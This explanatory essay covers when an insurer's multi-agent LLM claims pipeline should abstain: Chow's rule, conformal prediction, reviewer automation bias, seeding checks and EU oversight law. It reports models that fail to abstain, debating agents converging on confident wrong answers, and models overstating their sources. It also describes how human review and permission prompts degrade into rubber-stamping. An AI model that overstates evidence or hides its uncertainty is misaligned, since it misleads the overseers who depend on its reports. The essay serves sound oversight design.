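The rule is optimal only if *p* is exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exactness impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that errors in the estimate matter only if they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. The insurer pays automatically whether the chance of error is 0.1% or 1%, so mistaking one for the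 other doesn't change the decision.

The insurer therefore needs its most accurate estimates near 2.5%, and accuracy there requires many labeled claims. If adjusters find 10 bad payouts among 400 claims with similar scores, the observed rate is 2.5%, but the true rate could be from about 1.2% to 4.6%.

### When the reviewer is also wrong

Reviewers miss some bad payouts too. If an adjuster misses a share *m* of them, a review costs *r* + *pmL* on average, and the threshold becomes

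$$p < \frac{r}{(1-m)L}$$

With *m* at 20%, it rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. An adjuster may also wrongly refuse a share *f* of the good payouts, each at a cost *F* in complaints and repeated work. Then the threshold is

$$p < \frac{r + fF}{(1-m)L + fF}$$

If *f* is 2% and *F* is $1,000, the threshold is 70/1,620, or 4.3%. A less reliable reviewer raises the threshold because each review prevents less harm for the same price. If adjusters caught only 2.5% of bad payouts, even a payout certain to be wrong wouldn't be worth a $50 review.

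These formulas assume that adjusters are equally reliable on every claim, but they may well miss more bad payouts on claims that also confuse the evaluator. If they miss half of the bad payouts in that group, the threshold for the group is 5%, before counting the cost of wrong refusals. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that the cost of declining is fixed only when the next decision maker's expected loss is constant. The decision to decline should be judged by the result of the whole system, including whoever decides the cases passed on.

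### Deciding fewer cases

For a system that can abstain, *coverage* is the share of cases it decides, and *selective error* is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Lowering the level of uncertainty above which the system abstains usually reduces both.

Of the insurer's 10,000 claims, 1,200 have bad payouts. A calibrated evaluator might sort all 10,000 into five groups: 4,000 claims with a 0.5% chance of error, 2,000 with 2%, 1,500 with 5%, 1,000 with 15% and 1,500 with 61%. The table assumes the reviewer is always right.

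| Highest chance of error automated | Coverage | Selective error | Bad payouts sent | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 0.5% | 20 | $340,000 |
| 2% | 60% | 1.0% | 60 | $320,000 |
| 5% | 75% | 1.8% | 135 | $395,000 |
| 15% | 85% | 3.4% | 285 | $645,000 |
| 61% | 100% | 12.0% | 1,200 | $2,400,000 |

Automating only the first two groups costs the least, which is consistent with the 2.5% threshold. An insurer could easily misapply that threshold to the average error across automated claims instead of to each group. If it also automates the 5% group, its selective error is only 1.8%, which is below 2.5%. But each claim in that group costs $100 on average when the insurer pays it automatically and $50 when an adjuster reviews it, so automating all 1,500 wastes $75,000.

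The first abstentions prevent the most errors. Reviewing the riskiest 1,500 claims prevents 915 bad payouts, or one for every 1.6 reviews. Preventing one bad payout takes 20 reviews in the 5% group and 50 in the 2% group. At $50 each, those 50 reviews cost $2,500, more than the $2,000 lost to a bad payout. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) states Chow's general version of this result, in which the slope of the curve relating errors to abstentions equals the threshold, so each further abstention prevents less error.

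An insurer that publishes only its selective error, the error rate on claims the system decides, can lower that figure by abstaining often. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* recommends reporting both unsupported answers and false abstentions, where the system declined despite sufficient evidence. False abstentions increase as rules are added. Five independent rules that each stop 3% of good claims would together stop about 14%.

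### Split conformal prediction

Chow's rule needs a calibrated probability, and language models' stated probabilities are often badly calibrated. Split conformal prediction can still use them to produce a set of possible answers, and it limits how often that set leaves out the right one. For example, the insurer could require the set of possible causes of damage to contain the true cause for at least 95% of claims.

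1. **Collect labels.** Adjusters establish the true cause for 199 claims that nobody used to build or tune the pipeline.
2. **Run the pipeline.** For each claim, the unchanged pipeline gives a probability for each possible cause, such as burst pipe, slow leak, storm or fire.
3. **Score each claim.** The score is one minus the probability that the pipeline gave to the *true* cause. A high score means that the pipeline thought the truth unlikely.
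4. **Find the cutoff.** Code sorts the 199 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 200 \times 0.95 \rceil = 190$$

where *n* is the number of labelled claims, α is the error target and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 190th smallest score is 0.88.

5. **Build the set for a new claim.** The code keeps every cause whose score is 0.88 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.12.
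6. **Act on the size of the set.** If one cause remains, the pipeline continues with it. If several remain, or none, the claim goes to an adjuster.

For the kitchen floor, the pipeline might give 0.55 to a burst pipe, 0.41 to a slow leak and very little to the rest. Two causes remain, so an adjuster has to choose between them. If the pipeline had given 0.93 to a burst pipe, only that cause would have remained.

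The limit follows from a counting argument. If the new claim is of the same kind as the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are put in order. In 190 of those places, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the true cause stays in the set. The limit holds even if the pipeline's probabilities are poor, but the sets are then larger and more claims need review.

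The 95% is an average over all claims, so the rate for slow leaks could be far lower. It is also an average over the possible sets of 199 labelled claims. For any one set, the true rate will usually lie between about 92% and 98%.

The 5% limit also applies to all claims taken together, so the error rate can be higher among the claims that the system automates. Suppose the set leaves out the true cause for 50 of 1,000 claims, and the system automates the 400 claims whose sets contain just one cause. If all 50 misses are among those 400, 12.5% of the automated decisions rest on a wrong cause, even though the method has met its 5% target.

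### Conformal Social Choice

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents that debate. In its system, Conformal Social Choice, three models from different developers answer a multiple-choice question and give each option a probability. They then see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own, for four rounds in total. Code averages their probabilities and applies a conformal cutoff computed from labelled questions in the same subject.

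The main test used 4,158 ten-option questions in eight subjects, from law to mathematics. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Including questions where the agents agreed from the start, the total was 586 unanimous wrong answers. The method flagged an answer when more than one option remained in the set. With a 5% error target, it flagged 81.9% of the 586 wrong answers and 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous answers that were right. About 4.3% of the unflagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers.

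These totals combine very different results by subject:

| Subject | Wrong unanimous answers flagged | Right unanimous answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 81.9% of 586 | 31.9% of 3,434 |
| Law | 97.5% of 162 | 95.9% of 344 |
| Engineering | 88.0% of 83 | 41.1% of 375 |
| Mathematics | 11.4% of 35 | 0.6% of 631 |

In law, the method flagged almost everything, so a flag gave little information about whether a particular answer was wrong. In mathematics, the agents' majority answer was right about 94% of the time, which almost met the 95% target already, and the method let through 31 of the 35 wrong unanimous answers. An insurer that wants fewer errors than its agents already make has to set a stricter target.

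But a stricter target may be unusable. When Wang and colleagues lowered the target to 1%, the sets grew as the debate went on, often to nearly all ten options. Debate made the agents more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. With a 1% target, those confident mistakes determined the cutoff, so the code could rule out very few options.

Simple thresholds did about as well at the 5% target. A rule that flagged any answer with an average probability below 0.95 flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 26.8% of the right ones. Two thresholds tuned on the labelled questions flagged about 80% of the wrong answers and 34% to 35% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and cite two advantages of the conformal method, its limit on average error and the list of plausible answers it gives the reviewer. The list adds little when the choice is between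 paying and refusing, because a set containing both options shows only that the system is unsure.

The 81.9% comes from looking back at the last round of debate. A system might save time by acting as soon as one option remains, but the guarantee doesn't cover that policy. On questions this policy decided before the last round, 90.0% to 96.8% of its answers were right, depending on the subject, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% when the system stopped as soon as the agents agreed. The largest gain was in law, from 67.9% to 90.0%, but the conformal policy decided only about 30 of the 551 law questions before the last round.

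The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Wang and colleagues split each set of questions at random, which makes the two halves alike. An insurer can't do this with next winter's claims, and a new kind of altered invoice would break the assumption, which the evaluator's measured error rates also depend on.

### Where the independence lies

Conformal Social Choice still gets its probabilities from the agents. If all of them read the January copy of the policy and assign 99% probability to "in force", a cutoff like the insurer's 0.88 leaves only that answer in the set, and the method fails the sorting test on that claim.

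The cutoff's independence comes from the adjusters' labels. If adjusters find many claims on which the agents were confidently wrong, the cutoff rises and more claims go to review. The labels can make the system more cautious overall, but they can't identify the claim with the lapsed policy. A conference version of Wang and colleagues' work recommends calibrating the pipeline's combined output instead of each agent, which means the labels also capture errors the agents share.

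Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, show that such a guarantee can hold even when the score behind it is uninformative. They split models' written answers into single claims and kept the claims that three models supported most strongly. The conformal target was for at least 90% of answers to contain no unsupported claim, with an empty answer counting as a success. On 125 biographies, scores based on agreement between the models met the target with 90.6%, and random scores met it with 90.3%.

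Agreement scores kept 3.1% of the supported claims, compared with 0.6% for random scores. Even with agreement scores, 60% of the answers were left empty. On medical questions, where far more of the original claims were right, agreement scores kept 37.3% of the supported claims, and the result was just below the target, at 89.8%.

A separate test on 60 short questions shows the gap between the guarantee and the error rate among decided cases. Each answer contained a single claim, so the system either answered or abstained. It was right or abstained in 90.4% of cases, but when it answered, it was right only 75.3% of the time.

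The guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels. A language model labelled the biography claims, and Rahali and colleagues used a second model to audit the labels. The second model missed 9 of 28 claims that people found unsupported. They conclude that the labels miss about one unsupported claim in three, so the true rate of fully supported answers may be lower than reported.

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, limit the expected false discovery rate, the share of *accepted* items that are wrong. This is closer to what an insurer needs. A system that decides few cases and gets many of them wrong can't meet the limit by abstaining on the rest. They use Learn-Then-Test, a procedure that tries different thresholds on labelled cases and keeps those for which a statistical test rules out too high an error rate.

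The score also penalizes disagreement between agents about the facts. With a 2% limit, the method reached 71.7% recall (normally the share of correct items that a system keeps), compared with 47.4% for simpler scores. The penalty can't detect the lapsed policy either, because the agents all agree on it.

The insurer would also need 149 labelled claims above a threshold to rule out an error rate over 2% there with 95% confidence, even if adjusters found no bad payouts among them. The 2% limit applies to the average, so the accepted group could still include claims with a chance of error above 2.5%, which the insurer should review under Chow's rule.

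### Do models abstain without a rule?

An insurer might avoid all this by using a model that abstains when it should, but older tests were discouraging. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included unanswerable questions, false premises and outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average.

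Some newer models have a much lower hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge. This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The lowest rate in November 2026 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The lowest was 28% when the test launched a year earlier, though the questions have changed since then.

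A low rate doesn't always mean a model is useful. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declines every question would score 0%. The test also covers only what models remember, so it doesn't measure whether they notice a missing page in a claim file.

Liu and colleagues found that how well frontier models abstain is largely independent of how well they complete tasks. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues tested 18 frontier models on over 3,500 questions and found that the models struggled to tell whether a question was ambiguous or beyond their ability. An insurer needs that distinction because it should ask the customer about an ambiguous claim form but send a claim beyond the model's ability to an adjuster.

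*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that even accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain consistently helped, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. An "unknown" value in the insurer's schema gives the model this option.

Instructions can also help a model decline to answer when it lacks the information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two small models on three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Without further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. However, Llama then also withheld an answer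 on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

The remaining errors were less obvious. The models often made a statement stronger than its source, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a plain "no". A stronger model, used as a judge, found such additions in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. In the insurer's pipeline, a plumber's "probably burst" could become "burst", and the evaluator's input would no longer show that the plumber was unsure. The study is small, with 30 cases by one author, and Mohammadi found that both people and model judges had trouble recognising these additions.

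Mohammadi also cites Setiawan's finding that telling a model to abstain works when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. The January copy of the policy is misleading evidence, so even a model that follows its instructions perfectly has no reason to abstain. The insurer therefore still needs the freshness check.

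## When does review by a domain expert help?

Expert review helps when the adjuster has knowledge or evidence that the agents lacked, and enough time and authority to use it. When a control stops a claim, the pipeline escalates it to her, assuming she will decide it better than the agents did. She may well do so, because she can recognise old water damage in a photograph, phone the plumber or notice that the policy copy dates from January. But reviewers often adopt the machine's answer, especially when checking takes extra effort.

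*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### Claims that always go to a person

The insurer should send some claims to an adjuster even when every check passes and the evaluator is confident.

| Reason | Example | Why a high score isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible effect | Approving the demolition of a damaged wall | Nobody can undo the decision if it turns out to be wrong |
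| Large loss | Paying $200,000 after a house fire | The insurer can't show that its error rate is low enough |
| Effect on rights or health | Accusing a customer of fraud, or refusing a family temporary housing | Most of the harm falls on the customer and is missing from the insurer's costs |
| Novel case | The first claim under a new policy wording | Adjusters haven't labelled any claims of this kind |
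| Conflict between controls | The policy database shows cover, but the billing system shows an unpaid premium | The score doesn't show which record is right |

The problem with large losses is partly statistical. If a review costs $50, Chow's cost threshold for a $200,000 payout is 50/200,000, or 0.025%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that, adjusters would have to label about 12,000 similar payouts without finding an error, and few insurers have that many house-fire claims.

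Code can apply most of these rules, because the amount, the proposed action and the policy wording are all fields in the claim record. Novelty is harder to detect. Code can recognise a new wording or an unfamiliar repair firm, but it won't recognise a new way of altering invoices.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Review over the loop costs the least per decision, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late. The claims in the table need someone in the loop, while reviewing a monthly sample may be enough for small, routine payouts.

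Involving a person in a decision doesn't by itself protect anyone's rights. The same book describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions increased racial disparity, because the participants anchored on the score.

### How experts respond to wrong advice

Psychologists call undue reliance on a machine's output *automation bias*. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

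Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group used it. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing three pieces of good advice rather than from being misled.

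Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An insurer's pipeline that is usually right would build the same trust, and even an adjuster with twenty years' experience might then miss many of its mistakes.

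Links to evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with excerpts from medical sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the physicians corrected almost five wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one.

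The risk was in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did.

Goldman's formula for the value of a second opinion measures the difference. Here it applies to decisions where either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first. When no source seemed to support the model, physicians switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 8% of those where it was wrong, so a switch multiplied the odds that the model was right by about 4. When a source did seem to support it, they switched in 77% and 65% of cases, so a switch multiplied the odds by only 1.2. In these cases the physicians were close to being reflectors, although they were experts in the subject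 and had answered alone first.

The numbers are small, and the supportive-looking sources were not assigned at random, so harder questions may have produced both hesitant physicians and misleading sources. Still, the insurer's adjuster faces much the same situation when the agents' summary gives "burst pipe" as the cause and links to a plumber's report that mentions only that water escaped from a pipe. The adjuster can mistake the link for proof that the pipe burst.

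Experts can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes that AI should read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians should read the rest. Clinicians would see AI advice only when they were unsure. This resembles the insurer's abstention rule, but an insurer should make exceptions for the claims in the table.

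There is less evidence from everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show how they reacted when the chatbot was wrong, which is what matters for a reviewer.

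### Judging before or after seeing the answer

The insurer could ask the adjuster to decide before she sees what the agents concluded. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. One group diagnosed written cases alone, then consulted a customised version of GPT-4 and revised their answers. The other group could use the model from the start. The first group scored 75% before consulting the model and 82% after, and the second group scored 85%, with no reliable difference between the two groups' final scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

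That doesn't make it the better order for reviewing claims. The model alone scored 87% by one of the paper's figures and 90% by another, well above the unaided physicians, so a physician who deferred to it would have done well. The researchers planted no errors, whereas an adjuster has to catch the cases that the agents got wrong.

The order affected the model too. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. Although the model had instructions to analyse the case independently, its list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first. If the insurer wants two separate opinions, it also has to keep the adjuster's notes away from the agents until the program has stored both verdicts.

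People who answer first can still give up a right answer. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had all recorded their own answers, yet they abandoned 15 of the 23 right ones for which the model's wrong answer seemed to have support. Gong and colleagues found the same with agents. Answering first helps because it leaves a record of any change. If the adjuster first writes "slow leak", then reads the agents' summary and changes to "burst pipe", the program can detect the change, which it couldn't do without her first verdict, and send the claim to a second adjuster.

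The physicians who answered first spent 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but an extra minute would matter in a six-minute review. The insurer might therefore require a first verdict only for the claims in the table and for a random sample of the rest.

### What the reviewer needs

For the kitchen floor claim, the adjuster's screen should first show the unresolved question of whether the pipe burst or had leaked for weeks. Below that, it should show the original photographs, report and invoice, because a summary can contain only what the agents noticed. She should be able to pay the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence, and each option should take about the same effort.

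Review works better when approving and rejecting an AI decision take equal effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. An insurer that lets adjusters approve with one click but requires a written justification for every refusal creates the same bias.

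Better summaries of an agent's work can help reviewers find errors faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. With an ordinary log of the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. An insurer that judged such a display by whether its adjusters liked it would therefore overestimate how much it helped.

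Subject knowledge seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on six tasks each, two of which contained a defect that was easy to overlook. They resolved the defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who rated their knowledge of Python highly did better, while those with more experience of AI agents did not. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, participants confidently missed defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. Similarly, an insurance adjuster checking for a slow leak would do better to look for old stains around the pipe than to check that the invoice has a date and a signature.

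Warnings about particular cases can help reviewers. In another randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

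The traffic light was based on the average rating of three models from different developers, and it worked on errors people planted. The light could well be green for an error that all the models share, which might make the adjuster less careful than having no light.

The reviewer also needs the authority to override the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling overseers plainly that they have this authority, training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that an override doesn't harm their careers. If the insurer ranks its adjusters by claims closed per hour, every refusal that needs a phone call hurts the adjuster's ranking.

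### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose a much larger insurer handles 10,000 claims a day and escalates 8% of them. At six minutes each, the 800 reviews take 4,800 minutes, or 80 hours. Ten adjusters who did nothing else for eight hours could just manage it. With *H* reviewer hours, *N* claims and an escalation rate *e*, the time available for each review, in minutes, is

$$t = \frac{60H}{Ne} = \frac{60 \times 80}{10{,}000 \times 0.08} = 6$$

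If the escalation rate doubles to 16% and the staff stays the same, *t* falls to three minutes. If the adjusters keep spending six minutes on each claim, 800 claims go unreviewed each day, and after a five-day week 4,000 households are waiting. Even at 8%, the adjusters have no spare time, so one day of extra storm claims leaves a backlog that they can't clear on ordinary days.

Escalating more claims can therefore let more bad payouts through. Suppose 200 of the original 800 claims have bad payouts, and adjusters with six minutes per claim catch 80% of them, or 160. Doubling the escalation rate adds 800 less suspicious claims, of which only 40 have bad payouts. If the catch rate drops to 60% when adjusters have three minutes per claim, they catch 144 of the 240 bad payouts, 16 fewer than before. Doubling the escalation rate helps only if the catch rate stays above 160/240, or about 67%.

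How quickly accuracy falls with time depends on the work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% mark to follow the AI, 29 times to the right side and 38 times to the wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often they followed wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 of the 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher.

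The choice of system also affects how many cases people must review, even when accuracy is nearly the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without review differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For an insurer handling 10,000 claims a day, that difference comes to 960 reviews a day, or 96 hours of work at six minutes each.

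### Review in name only

Expert review can become a formality when reviewers have almost no time for each case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) reported that a program at Cigna, an American health insurer, flagged treatments that didn't match its list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. Spending six minutes on each request would have raised the total review time from about 100 hours to about 30,000. The program used an ordinary matching rule, so this can happen without a language model.

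Users of AI agents get into a similar habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. A plan gives the user something substantial to judge, although many of those rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake by the agent.

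A 97% approval rate is reasonable if 97% of the commands are safe, so Anthropic also tested directly whether people refuse dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the likely reason for the drop, but testers who click through requests quickly also reach 50 sooner, which could explain part of it.

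Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The test makes human review look worse than it has to be. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the requests. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The result supports sending the insurer's adjusters a few whole claims with a clear question, and leaving the hundreds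 of small permissions to its policy checks.

### Checking the reviewers

Anthropic's test is an example of *seeding*, or mixing cases with a known answer into the reviewers' normal work. The insurer could take 100 old claims with sound payouts, alter each so the payout is wrong, and spread them over a month's queue. If the adjusters refuse 80, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87%. At 800 reviews a day, the seeded claims add less than 1% to the work. The payment program has to identify the seeded claims so that approving one never sends money.

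Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real mistakes. An adjuster who is paying attention will notice an invoice for a million dollars, but she has to open the billing record to find that a policy has lapsed since the January copy attached to the claim. The insurer should also plant valid claims to measure how often she flags them by mistake.

In a *blind second review*, another adjuster decides the same claim from the original file, without seeing the first verdict. This covers real claims, including kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. It also allows an estimate of what both adjusters missed, using the method by which ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose that in 1,000 claims one adjuster finds 90 bad payouts and the other finds 80, with 60 in common. The first adjuster caught 60 of the second one's 80, or 75%. If that rate holds for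 all bad payouts, the total is

$$\frac{90 \times 80}{60} = 120$$

Together they found 110, so about 10 got past both. The method assumes that the adjusters miss payouts independently, but two people can make correlated errors just as two agents can. If both tend to overlook the same altered invoices, their finds overlap more and the method underestimates how many payouts got past both.

The *override rate*, the share of the agents' proposals that reviewers change, takes no extra work to collect but is hard to interpret. A low rate can mean good agents or inattentive adjusters, and a high one can mean many needless refusals. If the insurer knows roughly how many proposals are bad, it can use the rate to calculate the largest share of them that the adjusters could have caught. For example, if a quarter of the 800 escalated payouts are bad (200) and the adjusters refuse 5% of the 800 (40),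 they caught at most 20% of the bad ones. A sudden drop in the rate after a rise in workload is also a good reason to seed more claims.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

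*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

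The kitchen-floor claim would probably fall outside Article 14 even in Europe, because the 2024 text of Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention home insurance claims. A European insurer would still have to consider Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In many cases where Article 22 allows such decisions, the person has a right to human intervention.

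### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that a duty of human oversight can shift blame without making anyone safer. Suppose the law requires an adjuster to approve every refusal, and the insurer gives her three minutes and a summary for each one. When a family wrongly loses its cover, she is the person who approved the decision. The insurer can say a qualified person reviewed the claim, and the company that sold the agents can say its product only made a recommendation. Having a reviewer may also reassure a regulator who would otherwise have asked whether the agents were good enough to use. M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for effective oversight, cites Elish's paper and another on the flaws of requiring human oversight of government algorithms.

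The trials provide some support for this argument. If physicians with 20 hours of AI training follow planted errors, a law requiring adjusters to sign isn't enough to make them catch mistakes.

Defenders can reply that the example breaches the duty. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight and Article 26 requires competence and authority, so three minutes with a summary shouldn't count. A person can also do things that the agents can't, such as listening to the customer, accepting a document that nobody has scanned, or admitting that a rule makes no sense in a particular case. Without a reviewer, a family that wrongly lost its cover might find nobody with the power to change the decision.

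The reply is persuasive only if someone measures whether the oversight works. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no catch rate, so an insurer could write a careful oversight policy and never learn that its adjusters miss most of the bad decisions. It could find out by planting test claims with known answers and having a second adjuster review some cases without seeing the first decision. The insurer should also log which documents the adjuster opened, how long she had and how many claims were waiting. If a wrong refusal ends in court, that log can show whether she was careless or her managers gave her too little time.

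## How many failures would these controls reach together?

Every control, including review by an adjuster, lets some bad payouts through, so the insurer uses several and relies on one to catch what another missed. How well this works depends on the order of the controls, on what happens when one breaks down, and above all on whether they miss the same claims.

### The order of the controls

The order of the controls depends largely on what each one needs. The policy check can't compare a payout with a limit until the schema check has confirmed that the payout is a number. The evaluator can't reliably judge a repair cost if the price list is out of date, so the freshness check runs before the evaluator. The precondition check runs last because the facts can change while a claim waits for an adjuster.

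| Control | What it needs | Rough cost | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | The proposal | Almost nothing | The agent corrects the form and tries again |
| Policy check | Valid fields and the claim record | Almost nothing | The program blocks the payment or sends it to someone with authority |
| Freshness check | Dates and versions of the sources | A database query | The program fetches the current source and repeats the checks that used the old one |
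| Evaluator | Complete, current evidence | About a cent | The system abstains and an adjuster gets the claim |
| Adjuster | The original file and a clear question | About $50 | The adjuster pays, refuses or asks for evidence |
| Precondition check | The approved payment and live systems | A database query | The program cancels the payment and reopens the claim |

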